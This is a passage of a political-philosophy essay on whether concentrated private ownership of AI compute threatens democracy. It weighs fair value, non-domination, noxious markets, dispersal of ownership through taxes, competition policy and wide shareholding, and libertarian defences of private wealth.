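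It is doubtful whether such a block could ever achieve enough. Rawls gave equal liberty strict priority over economic goals, but Okun objects that no society could honour that ranking, because people have different amounts of money and money will always buy some influence. The philosopher William Edmundson, whose argument Bennett and colleagues summarise, concludes more radically that fair value is out of reach as long as the means of production are privately owned. Rawls himself thought that it required wide ownership of property as well as campaign rules. Okun gives up on perfection. He thinks a rich man does little harm by buying newspaper space to air his opinions, but a great deal by buying legislators. This is sensible, but it replaces a strict principle with a judgement about how much inequality of influence is tolerable.

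Unequal influence also comes from fame, eloquence and good organisation. In Bennett and colleagues' edited volume, Richard Arneson points out that private money could sometimes offset these advantages, as when a rich backer gives an unknown candidate a chance against a celebrity. Brian Kogelmann adds that small, well-organised groups would still win favours from the state even if everyone had the same wealth. Defenders of fair value can reply to Arneson that public funding would help the unknown candidate without leaving her indebted to anyone. Kogelmann's point shows that limits on donations would not make influence equal, but it is hardly a reason to do without them.

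### Dependence on a supplier

Rawls's principle applies less to the ministry, because the cloud company has spent nothing on politics and each citizen's chance of influencing an election is unchanged. The republican tradition in political philosophy, which is unrelated to the American party, treats the case very differently. Its best-known living exponent, Philip Pettit, defines freedom as non-domination. A person is dominated if someone else can interfere in her choices at will, without being answerable for it. The standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never give a harsh order, but the slave lives as she likes only because he allows it, and she has good reason to keep him happy.

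A ministry that runs on one company's servers may be in a similar position. It cannot be unfree in the way a person can, but it acts for the citizens, and if it can work only as long as the company permits, unelected people have power over the citizens' government. The ministry's consent doesn't remove that power, just as signing a contract wouldn't make a slave free.

This explains a case that Okun could not resolve. He imagined the vice-president of a manufacturing company calling on a congressman whose district has high unemployment. The visitor says the company might build a plant there and asks whether it could expect a friendly representative. Okun thought that nobody in the scene was doing anything wrong, yet he found something wrong with it, and he could not write a code of conduct that would separate proper from improper dealings of this kind. He was looking for a wrongful act, but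 a republican would say that the trouble lies in the congressman's dependence on a decision the company can make as it pleases, and that this dependence existed before the visit. A company choosing where to build a data centre would have the same hold over him, and this is the structural power that Walzer's ban on exchanges cannot reach.

Since no purchase takes place, the remedy has to remove the company's discretion. A contract could require the company to keep the service running throughout a dispute, with a court able to enforce this within hours. The ministry could also keep a tested copy of its systems with another provider. Either measure would reduce the company's power without changing who owns the data centre.

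Critics of republicanism reply that on this definition almost everyone is dominated. A power company could black out a hospital, and any group of neighbours could combine to rob the household next door. The critics say that a threat should be measured by its probability, so the household is free enough if nobody is likely to rob it. Republicans answer that it matters why the probability is low. Neighbours fear the police and the courts, whereas only kindness restrains a kind master. This answer works well for a ministry with no backup and no quick legal remedy, but less well for routine services, because legal control is never complete and republicans have to say how much of it is enough.

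Governments and data centre owners may also depend on each other. A government can usually seize a data centre on its own territory, which limits the owner's power over its ministries, although seizing the buildings may not secure the engineers or the software. A small country whose ministry runs on servers abroad cannot seize them.

Republicans also disagree about who should exercise control. Bennett and colleagues report that John McCormick considers Pettit's version aristocratic. McCormick instead favours bodies modelled on the Roman tribunes, an office closed to aristocrats. For cloud contracts, a modest equivalent would be an oversight board that excluded anyone with a financial stake in the suppliers.

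### Four tests for a market

Satz's chapter *Noxious Markets* sets out four features that make a market objectionable, and these can be used to judge the ministry's contract as a market transaction.

- Weak agency: buyers or sellers lack important information, or other people trade on their behalf.
- Vulnerability: one side is desperate, or badly needs something that only a few suppliers can provide.
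- Extreme harm to individuals, such as destitution.
- Extreme harm to society, such as encouraging servility or undermining democratic government.

A high score on one of Satz's tests can be enough to condemn a market, and none of the tests depends on what the good means. Satz illustrates the advantage of this with a memo in which Lawrence Summers, then chief economist of the World Bank, argued that poor countries should take in more of the rich world's pollution. The memo outraged people with quite different views of nature, including some who had no objection to companies trading pollution rights inside the United States. The poor countries' weak bargaining position explains the outrage better than views of nature do, and so does the likelihood that corrupt governments would be making the deal for the people affected.

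The ministry's contract does badly on vulnerability if few companies can host its systems, and badly on harm to society if a failure would stop the government from working. Agency is less of a problem because ministries have lawyers, though the citizens who would suffer had no part in the negotiations. Satz would match the remedy to the problem, so the first step would be to create an alternative to the supplier. She reserves outright bans for markets that undermine people's standing as equals whatever the terms, such as a market in votes. *Democracy & “Noxious” Markets* (Satz, 2023) adds that people who sell their votes are trading something they do not fully own as individuals. The secret ballot supports the ban because a buyer cannot check whether the seller voted as agreed.

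Satz comes close to the republicans in her discussion of the *Titanic*, which on Schelling's account had enough lifeboats only for first class. She imagines a version in which every passenger could afford a lifeboat place, knew the risks, and chose whether to pay for one. This still seems wrong to her, because once the ship is sinking, the people in the boats have extreme power over those in the water and could sell them a seat or demand their service for life. A ministry that saved money by not having a backup provider is much like the passenger who bought the cheaper ticket. Even if it understood the risk when it signed the contract, it and its provider do not later deal with each other as equals.

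The theory's weak point is the idea of interacting as equals. Satz concedes that philosophers disagree about what this means, so she may have replaced one contested standard with another. Her own account is fairly concrete, holding that people should be able to make claims on one another without having to beg or push others around. That is easier to check than the social meaning of health care, but it still leaves much room for dispute about donations. *Noxious Markets* also describes two ideals of democracy, government among equals and joint deliberation about the common good, which would require different degrees of regulation of political influence.

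Satz notes that by 2009 the United States had more private military contractors than troops in Afghanistan. Citizens who never expect to serve need not think hard about whether their country should go to war. AI systems that do soldiers' work could let a government wage war with even less involvement from its citizens. This concern applies even if the supplier of those systems is willing and obedient.

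### Authority inside and outside the company

A veto over a military use raises the question of who is entitled to decide. Elizabeth Anderson examined that question within firms in *Private Government* (2017). She used "government" to mean any arrangement in which some people can give others orders and punish disobedience. It is private when those who take the orders have no say in them and no standing to demand reasons. She argued that most American workplaces fit this description, since employers can dismiss workers for almost any reason, including what they do or say outside work.

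Anderson's argument, like Walzer's about factories, faces the objection that workers can leave. Anderson replied that the right to emigrate does not turn a dictatorship into a democracy, and that the state's laws give employers their authority. Satz argues that leaving is hard because employers usually replace workers more easily than workers replace jobs, and because losing a job disrupts a whole family. She also cites a 1960s study of five countries in which workers whose employers consulted them felt more capable of dealing with government. The objection is still strong for an AI researcher with several job offers, so Anderson's argument fits an AI company's cleaners and data labellers better than the people who build its models.

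On Anderson's account, a company's veto over military use is suspect if executives impose it without consulting the staff, and so is a military contract that they impose over staff objections. Her remedy is to give workers a voice through unions or board seats, which does not block any exchange. If the whole workforce voted for the veto, that would resolve Anderson's complaint but not the government's, which was that a private company was deciding how the army fights.

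The philosopher Seth Lazar's *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) examines the power over outsiders that comes from running the computer systems through which people now interact, such as social media, search engines and AI models. Unlike a telephone line, these systems can monitor and change interactions as they happen, so whoever runs them can govern the people who use them. Lazar argues that this power is justified only if it serves good ends, follows legitimate procedures and is held by someone with the authority to use it, but he doesn't want to abolish it. A platform that removes only harmful posts might meet the first condition but fail the second if it applied secret rules, or the third if it had no right to set them.

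If the veto stops the army from using the company's models to commit an atrocity, it serves a good end. Legitimate procedure might require the company to publish its rule in advance, apply it equally to every customer and hear appeals. Authority is the hardest condition to meet, because skill at building models does not entitle anyone to direct a war. How the company enforces its rule also matters, since Lazar distinguishes pre-empting an act from coercing the person who would perform it. An army can break a contract and answer for it later, but if the model itself refuses the task, the army may not have that option.

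The obvious objection is that nobody needs authority to refuse work. A printer who turns down a pamphlet isn't governing its author. Lazar's conditions apply to power over others, so the best reply, which Walzer could also give, is that refusing the army counts as governing only when the army has no substitute. Lazar's argument also applies to the government, which needs good ends as well as legal authority when it uses AI. The argument is weaker against a company that only rents out machines. Lazar counts cloud services among his intermediaries, but he is mainly interested in systems that actively reshape how people deal with each other.

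### How the arguments divide over the three acts

| Argument | Donation to a candidate | Unused power to cut off a ministry | Veto over a military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific egalitarianism | Wrong if it works like extra votes | No direct objection | No direct objection, since the concern is who serves |
| Fair value | Clearly wrong if large | Wrong only if officials start to give way | Wrong if it settles public policy |
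| Noxious markets | Needs regulation | Wrong if suppliers are few and failure would be disastrous | Wrong on the same conditions |
| Non-domination | Wrong if the candidate comes to depend on the donor | Clearly wrong unless law or a backup restrains the company | Wrong if the army has no substitute |
| Private government | Wrong if managers press staff to contribute | Outside the argument | Wrong if staff have no say |
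| Algorithmic power | Mostly outside the argument | Applies weakly to plain hosting | Needs good ends, fair procedure and authority |

Fair value concerns how citizens' influence compares, while non-domination concerns whether anyone holds uncontrolled power, so a society can meet one standard and fail the other. A candidate with a thousand rich donors depends on no single one of them, so a republican may find no domination, but the rich as a group still have more influence than the poor. In the ministry's case, citizens could have exactly equal influence on elections while a single company could shut down the government they elected.

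Political donations and the power to cut off compute service also call for different kinds of law. A legislature can cap donations without knowing anything about the compute market. To control the power to cut off service, officials have to know how long it would take to replace that service, which changes as suppliers enter and leave the market.

These arguments differ most over the company's veto, because the simplest way to end it is to compel the company to serve. That would return the decision to an elected government, as fair value seems to require. But Pettit's republicans fear unchecked power in the state as much as in private hands, and a government that could conscript any AI model for any operation would have a good deal of it. They have reason to prefer a second supplier, so that the army doesn't depend on one company and that company can still refuse. If every capable supplier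 refused the same operation, a republican would have to decide whether the companies were dominating the government or protecting people from it. The answer would depend largely on whether courts and legislatures could still restrain the army.

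## The case for spreading ownership instead of blocking conversion

Creating a second supplier is a form of dispersal, and an army that can turn to one has much less to fear from the first supplier's veto. Walzer would tolerate monopoly as long as the law prevented dominance. Supporters of dispersal doubt that the law can do this. They expect large holdings to be converted into political power whatever the rules are, so they would limit the holdings or share them out.

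### A ceiling on personal wealth

Limitarianism is the view that nobody should have more money than a fully flourishing life requires. *Having Too Much* (Robeyns 2017) calls money above that line surplus and argues that it undermines democracy. A poor woman who gives $100 to a campaign has to go without something she needs. Someone who gives surplus money loses almost nothing that matters to her well-being, so she is able and likely to spend it on influence.

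Robeyns describes four ways to turn money into power, drawn from the philosopher Thomas Christiano. Politicians owe favours to their donors, and donors also help decide who can afford to stand for office. Rich people shape opinion through newspapers, lobbyists and think tanks. Large firms can defeat a policy by threatening to move production abroad.

Robeyns also replies to Walzer. If the only problem is that wealth can buy political power, a state could reform campaign finance, fund public broadcasting and leave fortunes alone. Dean Machin has proposed making the super-rich choose between a 100% tax on wealth above a threshold and the loss of some political rights. Robeyns thinks some such measures are necessary but that none would restore political equality, because so much influence bypasses formal institutions. For example, a billionaire without a vote could still fund a think tank or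 call a minister she knows.

This reply creates a difficulty for Robeyns, because people influential enough to get around campaign law may also be influential enough to stop a ceiling on wealth from passing. But while a ceiling may be harder to pass than a donation limit, it may also be easier to keep, because it takes away much of the money its opponents would use to attack it. A donation limit leaves them with all their money, and they can spend decades trying to overturn it.

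The ceiling amounts to a top tax rate of 100%. Robeyns reports a consensus among economists that a rate of about 70% raises the most revenue, since higher rates discourage people from earning. She accepts the lost revenue where political equality is the goal, though it weakens her other argument, that surplus money should meet urgent needs. Caranti and Alì (2021), in *The Limits of Limitarianism*, distinguish extreme wealth from the gap between the super-rich and everyone else, and deny that her argument protects political equality. Her ceiling does look arbitrary for this purpose, because there is no reason why the sum a person needs to flourish should match the sum at which money starts to buy influence.

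A limit on personal fortunes also doesn't apply to companies. If millions of modest savers owned a hyperscaler, none of them would exceed the limit, but the company could still threaten to build its next data centre elsewhere. Robeyns's proposal does more to limit influence through donations and newspapers than to limit this structural power, which is where ownership of compute matters most.

### Rawls and Edmundson on productive capital

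In *Justice as Fairness* (2001), Rawls rejected welfare-state capitalism, which pays generous benefits but lets a small class own nearly all the means of production. He expected that class to control the economy and, indirectly, political life. He preferred either liberal socialism or a property-owning democracy, a term he took from the economist James Meade. The latter spreads capital and education widely from the start, partly by taxing inheritances, so that the state has less to correct afterwards.

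In *John Rawls: Reticent Socialist* (2017), Edmundson argues that Rawls should have chosen socialism. He reasons that private owners of the largest productive assets would always have the means and the motive to regain a political advantage, so citizens could never be confident that their equal influence would last. Edmundson would make the chief means of production public and leave small businesses and personal belongings in private hands.

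Frontier compute looks like a natural candidate for Edmundson's list if much of the economy comes to depend on a few clusters. But the list would be hard to write because the size of the largest site doubles every seven months, so a law that covered clusters above a fixed size would soon cover ordinary ones. The law would have to define the clusters by how much other people depend on them, which is harder to measure.

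### Capital without workers

Rawls and Edmundson wrote about economies in which owners need workers. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, considers what would happen if owners stopped needing them. Trammell is an economist, and Dwarkesh Patel hosts the podcast on which Dylan Patel forecast the laboratories' share of compute.

Trammell and Patel start from Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. Extra hammers are of little use without more workers to use them, so as owners accumulated hammers, the return on each one fell and workers became more valuable. Wages rose, and capital's share of income in developed countries stayed between about 20% and 40%.

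Full automation would remove this correction. The term here means that machines can produce every good or service, or a close substitute, and that capital is abundant. Robots would remain useful no matter how many there were, because they wouldn't depend on human labor, and nearly all income would go to the robots' owners.

Trammell and Patel illustrate the result with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the income figure would rise to about 0.75. They expect even greater inequality, because poorer households hold much of their wealth in houses, which would gain little from automation, while the coefficient for share ownership is probably well above 0.9. After that,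 the people who saved most and had access to the best private investments would see their share of wealth keep growing. Private firms already hold 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000.

Concentrated ownership of one product need not matter much. Two firms grow 60% to 80% of America's carrots, with little effect on inequality. But Trammell and Patel warn that concentrated ownership of capital in general would also concentrate political and military power.

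Trammell and Patel conclude that a steep, progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. A tax on consumption would do less economic damage, but it would not change who owns the robots and data centres. They want to spread ownership more widely, and accept that this would slow growth.

Trammell and Patel also consider the objection that democracy could not survive such an economy, because ordinary people gained the vote when industry came to depend on them. They reply that power can come from being needed for production or from being able to destroy. AI may let many more people do great harm, for example by engineering viruses. They suggest that, with some imagination, a society might leave its citizens enough of this power to demand a say in its laws but too little to cause a catastrophe.

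This is the least convincing part of the essay. Strikers can return to work after an agreement, but nobody can recall a virus, and one person could release it without consulting the rest. A reader commented that biological weapons threaten people more than machines, so they would deter a heavily automated state less. Such a state would also have a reason to want fewer people who could make them. If destructive power is a poor substitute for withholding labour, ownership of the machines matters even more.

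### What the critics say

Albrecht (2026) replies in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that labour's share of income would fall to zero only under extreme conditions. One is that people have no comparative advantage in any task. The other is that capital grows without limit, which requires the return on capital to stay above what savers demand, however much capital already exists. If savers want 3% a year and AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year, mostly because newer models make it obsolete, each new machine has to keep returning more than 33% a year for ever. Albrecht finds it more plausible that capital's share would settle at a high level, perhaps 60% or 70%, with workers still earning wages.

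He thinks a capital tax would hurt workers in that world. If savers insist on a 4% return after tax and the government takes half of all returns, they will invest less until capital is scarce enough to earn 8% before tax. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, and their wages fall. If all governments agreed on the tax, capital could not escape it by moving abroad, but savers could still spend their money instead of investing it.

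Albrecht's point is serious for the decades when most people still live on wages. It weakens as wages shrink, and even before then a worker might receive more from the tax revenue than she lost in pay. He also measures how income is divided between labour and capital, whereas supporters of dispersal care about who owns the capital. A progressive tax would spare small savers, who might build some of the capital that the richest no longer would.

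The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's assumptions but considers the assumptions absurd. His main complaint in *Dos Capital* is that Trammell and Patel assume humans will keep owning the capital and property rights will survive. If the law let AI systems own property, AIs would be the best investors and would end up with nearly everything. He isn't troubled by some people owning galaxies while everyone else lives in comfort, though he grants that great wealth soon becomes power.

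He also doubts that anyone would be in a position to impose the tax. A strong state could tax capital worldwide by controlling its movement and pressuring weaker countries, but voters would no longer have the economic or military power to make it do so. Mowshowitz also opposes wealth taxes today, and expects California's proposed one to drive technology companies out. If he is right on both counts, governments have only a short time to act, after the tax stops doing more harm than good and before voters lose the power to insist on it.

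### How fast capital could leave

Trammell and Patel use an example to show why a tax in one country might fail. An investor has 100 units of capital in each of two countries, and one country raises its tax. She leaves her 100 units there but puts all her new investment into the other country. If she earns a return of *r* a year, her total after *t* years is 200 × (1 + *r*)^*t*. When (1 + *r*)^*t* reaches 1.5, her total is 300, and the low-tax country holds 200 of it, twice as much as the high-tax country.

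At a return of 5%, this takes about 8.3 years. At 100%, which might be possible in an economy where robots build robots, it takes about seven months. The calculation assumes that she reinvests all her returns, pays no tax on them, and has equipment that never wears out or loses value.

Depreciation makes a large difference for compute. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30% of their value a year. Suppose the investor earns 5% after depreciation and replaces old chips only in the low-tax country. After one year she has 70 units in the high-tax country and 140 in the low-tax one. Compute could therefore move quickly even at today's ordinary returns.

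A data centre needs electricity and permits, and a government that controls chip exports can slow the move abroad. Trammell and Patel still think a lasting tax would need international agreement, and they worry that the country attracting the most capital might grow powerful enough to defy the others.

### Competition policy

Breaking up companies or blocking their mergers spreads control without taxing anyone. Since the 1970s and 1980s, American competition policy has mainly protected consumers from high prices and poor service. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, wants to revive the older aim of limiting private power. Senator John Sherman, whose antitrust act became law in 1890, argued that a country that would not endure a king should not endure one over the necessities of life.

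Carvalho thinks regulators should consider how much of the economy each person or organisation controls, not just market shares. He imagines an investor who buys 51% of a company worth $100 billion. That company buys 51% of ten others worth $10 billion each, and each of those buys 51% of ten more worth $1 billion each. The investor now controls companies with a combined value of $300 billion but has a claim on only 30% of their profits, because that claim shrinks from 51% at the first level to about 26% at the second and 13% at the third.

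This approach would suit compute better than market shares do, since the hyperscalers fall below the usual threshold for high concentration. It could also take account of Amazon's and Google's several ties to Anthropic. Carvalho acknowledges that breaking up successful firms could discourage innovation, and he expects the AI industry to lobby heavily against the change.

Competition policy spreads control among companies but does little to spread income. That may be enough for a ministry that depends on a single cloud provider, but it does much less to protect elections. As Okun pointed out, the companies left after a giant firm is broken up can still afford to buy influence, and they may all want the same laws.

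### Public compute

A government could also build its own data centres, or pay for researchers and small companies to use someone else's. Paying for access spreads use but leaves the owner in control. Carvalho favours "sovereign" AI systems, owned and controlled domestically, so that democracies outside the United States do not have to rely on American companies for their economies and defence.

Sovereign systems need not be publicly owned. Carvalho's examples include supercomputers being built by two private companies, SoftBank in Japan and Scaleway in France. His Danish example, Gefion, belongs mostly to a private foundation. It opened with about 1,500 H100 chips, which have roughly 0.2% of the computing power of Amazon's site in Indiana. A machine of that size can support a country's scientists, but it would not replace a hyperscaler that withdrew its services.

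If a state did build on that scale, control would pass from several companies to one government. Citizens would share the income only if the government chose to pay it out, and their control over the compute would depend on how far they controlled the government. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent for such public control. Only a handful of people in Congress knew about it, and Harry Truman learned of it only after he became president.

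### Wide shareholding

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) favors letting investors everywhere, including foreign states, buy shares in the company or companies developing artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do. The companies would operate under government rules, and the host government would promise not to seize them. Bostrom hopes that powerful people with a stake in the project would defend it and that rival countries would have less reason to race against it.

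He argues that this would be fairer than nationalisation. If the United States took over the project and gave every American an equal stake, 95.8% of humanity would have no stake, and the Gini coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates the coefficient for world share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. The comparison works reasonably well for profits but is of little use for judging control, because whoever has a majority of the votes can outvote everyone else.

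Spreading ownership does not necessarily spread control. In Bostrom's own example, ordinary shares carry one vote each, while founders might receive shares with 1,000 votes each. Even when all shares have equal votes, savers often hold them through funds, and he notes that three fund managers control about a quarter of the votes in America's 500 largest listed companies. In its table, *Open global investment comparisons and critique* rates the model as low in concentration of power, but lists the host government and the laboratory's leaders as controlling the project.

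In the single-company version, governments might also waive competition law and restrict rivals' access to advanced chips. That would spread share ownership by concentrating compute in one company, which is the opposite of what Carvalho wants.

Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026 is a partial test of wide shareholding. It raised more than $107 billion and valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reported that the company set aside up to 20% of the offered shares for individual investors. At the offer price, that was about 1% of the company. The total raised included $26 billion of planned private sales to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, so some of the new owners were Anthropic's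 suppliers of compute.

Buyers of Anthropic's public shares received very little control. The company has five classes of common stock and sold only one to the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). A single special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters, leaving 49.9% for all the ordinary shares together (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*). Another special share lets a trust with independent trustees choose most of the board.

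According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic's stated reason is that its founders are unusually well equipped to protect its mission. Investors who wanted quicker profits might make the company less careful, and the trust means the founders do not govern alone. But neither the founders nor the trustees answer to the public, and most of the compute belongs to other companies.

### The redistributing state

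Walzer feared that ambitious people would compete to control a state that redistributes wealth. That objection is weaker against an occasional inheritance tax or merger rule than against constant equalising. Supporters of dispersal can add that a tax office applying a published rate has less discretion than an official who decides which donations are improper. Citizens who own capital are also better able to resist a government, which is much of the reason for spreading property instead of paying people an income.

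Carvalho would also choose some legislators by lot, as ancient Athens chose its councils and juries, because a narrow elite would find it harder to groom or finance people picked at random. These legislators would know less than professional politicians, but he thinks protecting citizens' interests will matter more than expertise once AI can supply it.

Public ownership of the chief means of production is a weaker answer to Walzer. Trammell and Patel observe that a state that owned all the capital would not have to plan the economy, since AI entrepreneurs could compete on its behalf. That might keep production efficient, but it would not help a citizen who opposed the government and depended on it for all her income.

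## The case against blocks: private wealth as a right and as a check on the state

Defenders of private wealth worry about blocks on conversion for much the same reason they worry about state ownership of all capital. They argue that a law strong enough to keep rich owners out of politics would leave officials with few opponents able to resist them. Some also think such a law would violate the owners' rights, whatever good it did.

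### Property and free speech

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, argued that whether a holding is just depends on how the owner acquired it. A person is entitled to something if she justly acquired it when nobody owned it, or if someone entitled to it sold or gave it to her. Nozick added a principle for correcting past violations of these rules. On this view, five companies can justly own most of the world's AI compute as long as they got it by free agreement.

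Nozick also denied that people have a right to a say in every decision that affects them. He imagined an owner who lends a group her bus for a year. They may come to rely on it, but they agreed at the start that she alone would decide what happened to it after that. A ministry whose cloud contract has run out is in much the same position. A republican would say that the company dominates the ministry, whereas Nozick would say that the company may decide what to do with its own property. He took the same view of private towns. If the founder had acquired the land justly, people who moved there could claim a say in running the town only if its rules gave them one. Walzer rejected this argument as a defence of Pullman's control over his town.

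A narrower argument starts from freedom of speech and doesn't need Nozick's theory of property. In the essay *Capitalism and Freedom* (reprinted in 1981), Milton Friedman pointed out that effective advocacy takes money for meetings and publications. A law that let people print what they liked but forbade them to buy paper would not leave them free to publish. American courts have accepted much of this reasoning, which would protect a compute owner that used its own models to write and distribute arguments against a bill.

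It would not protect everything an owner might do in politics. A donation pays for a candidate's speech, but it also gives her a reason to favour the donor. A company's threat to cut off a ministry's servers would be no more protected than blackmail, though both are made in words. Rawls would also limit some genuine speech, because a rich speaker can drown out a poor one. Defenders reply that officials would then be deciding how much criticism of officials to allow.

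The history of how today's wealth was acquired weakens the argument from property. Higdon, in *The CEO and the Spy*, points out that Cold War military spending paid for the internet and satellite positioning, and that Google, Amazon and Nvidia still benefit from tax breaks, subsidies and federal contracts. In Bennett and colleagues' volume, the philosopher Jessica Flanigan argues that unjust laws have helped to determine who owns what today. A government that simply withdrew from the economy would preserve the results, so she favours a basic income. Nozick himself came to think that inherited inequality was unfair. He suggested a tax that would let people pass on only what they had added to their own inheritance. Companies would not pay this tax, because they can exist indefinitely.

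A defender of property can accept all this and still oppose blocks. If a company received an unjust subsidy, it may owe taxpayers money, but that debt is no reason to limit what it says or whom it supports.

### A smaller prize

Nozick argued that wealthy people seek political power because the state can enrich some citizens at the expense of others. In his view, enlarging the state to protect it from the wealthy only makes it "a more valuable prize". They would gain little by capturing a state that did nothing but enforce contracts and protect people from force, theft and fraud. He added that much regulation began as a way to shield established firms from competition. A costly licence for training AI models could shield today's leading developers in the same way.

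Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Occupy the Mind* (2012) raised Nozick's argument in connection with the Wall Street bailouts. Data-centre builders may also come to want a bailout. Daniel Horowitz's column *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem* reports that the cloud company CoreWeave owes about $50 billion and that Nvidia could have to pay as much as $118 billion on its guarantees. Companies that might need public money have a reason to seek influence in Washington, however strictly the law limits donations.

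Public choice theory, which applies economic reasoning to politics, helps explain how companies win such favours. Economists call the pursuit of these favours rent seeking, where a rent is income beyond what a resource could earn in any other use. If ten companies lobby for one contract, all ten pay for lobbying but only one wins, so together they can waste more than the contract is worth.

The theory also explains Brian Kogelmann's point that organised groups would still win favours if everyone had the same wealth. Legislators attend most to voters who know their voting records. Corn farmers follow a bill on corn subsidies closely because their association tells them about it, while most of the people who pay for the subsidy never hear of it. The association can attract members with benefits such as crop insurance, but no comparable package would bring together everyone who loses from the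 subsidy.

Compute owners are even easier to organise than farmers because there are so few of them. Suppose a rule on grid connections is worth $500 million a year to five companies and adds $5 to the annual bills of 100 million households. Each company gains $100 million and can afford to watch every vote, but hardly any household would spend an afternoon to save $5. Giving every household the same wealth would change little as long as the five companies existed.

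Nozick also doubted that poorer voters could use their numbers to outvote the rich. Suppose the poorer half of the electorate could take $100 billion from the richer half, but needs a few votes from the middle and offers $30 billion for them. The richer half can offer $31 billion and still save $69 billion. It can also beat any higher offer, because the poorer half wants to keep some of the money. These offers are public policies, so a ban on donations would not stop them. But the example assumes that people vote only by income, and real elections often depend on other loyalties.

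Control of the military would be worth seeking even if the state were very small. Nozick's minimal state still has an armed force, and a company that supplied the force with AI models might gain power over it. Eric Mack, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, observes that this state resembles a business, with clients and a board of directors but no elections. As a monopoly it would face little competition, and Nozick mentions no constitutional limits on it. Such a state would need barriers against its suppliers at least as much as a larger one does.

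Kogelmann accepts that most people want a larger state than Nozick's, and he looks for ways to make the state's favours harder to buy. One proposal is to tax away the profit from a favour and share it among all citizens, but nobody can tell how much a company would have earned without the favour. Another is to award favours by lottery, which would be a bad way to choose a defence supplier but might suit scarce grid connections if every applicant met the same technical standard.

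Kogelmann prefers secret voting in legislatures. The public would learn whether a bill had passed and by how many votes, but not how each member had voted. A compute owner that backed a senator could never be sure the senator had voted its way. Voters would lose the same information, which is a serious drawback. Secret voting is itself a block, but it needs no official to judge who has spent too much on politics. Supporters of a smaller state could welcome it and still point out that every new government power creates another favour that the wealthy may try to buy.

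### Fortunes that can pay for dissent

In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), Milton Friedman argued that private wealth protects political freedom by keeping economic power out of rulers' hands. He thought a country had something like a fixed amount of political power, so a central government usually gained it at the expense of local ones. He saw no such limit on economic power, because one person could become a millionaire without making anyone else poorer. Many people could therefore hold it independently of the state and use it to resist the state.

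In the essay, Friedman asked how anyone could campaign for capitalism in a socialist country, even if its leaders sincerely wanted to allow it. The campaigner would need a salary, paper, a printer and a hall, and the government would control all of them. In a capitalist country, a radical has to persuade only a few of many possible backers. Marx, for example, relied on Engels, who made his money in business.

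Compute could become as necessary to a political campaign as paper was. An opposition party might need it to analyse the government's budget or answer voters' questions. If the state decided who could use compute and private owners could no longer resist, nobody with comparable resources could object when officials refused the party access.

The legal scholar John McGinnis makes a related argument in *Why Democracy Needs the Rich* (2026). According to Munger's review of the book, McGinnis thinks that journalists, academics and officials have more lasting influence than donors, and that they mostly agree with one another. He therefore sees rich people as one of the few counterweights to them. Rich people depend less on the state than most people do, and they can support causes that majorities neglect.

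But a handful of owners is a poor substitute for Friedman's many possible backers. Suppose each rich person independently has a 1% chance of supporting an unpopular cause. With 1,000 rich people, the cause is almost certain to find at least one backer. With five, the chance is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5%.

A dissenter may not need a compute owner's sympathy, though, because she could raise money elsewhere and rent capacity from any company that wanted her business. Friedman used the Hollywood blacklist to show how the profit motive can protect people with unpopular views. From 1947 the film industry refused to employ about 150 suspected communists and sympathisers. Some producers still bought scripts from blacklisted writers because they wanted good scripts, and one producer admitted this in 1959.

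The blacklist is also evidence against Friedman. Private studios enforced it for more than a decade, while Congress was investigating communism in the industry. The profit motive may protect dissenters even less when they need AI. A paper mill doesn't know what its customers will print, but a company that runs an AI model can inspect its customers' requests and refuse some.

Friedman's historical claim has also weakened. At a later symposium, Gordon Tullock, a founder of public choice theory, pointed out that nearly two-thirds of Sweden's national income passed through its government without any loss of political freedom. Friedman agreed that economic and political freedom were less closely linked than he had believed. He gave the example of Hong Kong, where an authoritarian government allowed considerable economic and civil freedom. The economist Assar Lindbeck thought that a country could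 remain free even if the state owned nearly all of its industry, as long as the newspapers stayed in private hands. Another participant asked where those newspapers would get their paper if the state owned the industry that supplied it.

### Dependent owners and the fear of nationalisation

Owners can restrain a government only if they can withstand its retaliation. Compute companies have a lot to lose, because they need building permits, export licences and often government contracts. In November 2026, after pressure from President Trump, Nvidia's board reinstated its chief executive, who had resigned over a scandal. According to Horowitz, Trump then suggested that the federal government take a stake in the company. Since the board gave way to the president on who runs the company, it is unlikely to restrain him on much else.

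Owners may also prefer allying with the government to fighting it. Munger, who admires McGinnis's book, concedes that as the state grows, more fortunes come from political access and fewer from success in the market. He thinks critics of wealth have a much stronger case against such fortunes. A hyperscaler that had grown rich on defence contracts would have little reason to oppose a larger defence budget.

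Defenders of private ownership conclude instead from this dependence that the government's reach is the main danger, and they fear it will end in a takeover. Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that the calls for control follow a long pattern, in which every major technological revolution eventually brings demands for central management or even public ownership in the name of safety, jobs or sharing the wealth. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026), attacks Republicans who used to call Democrats socialists and now give the federal government stakes in private companies.

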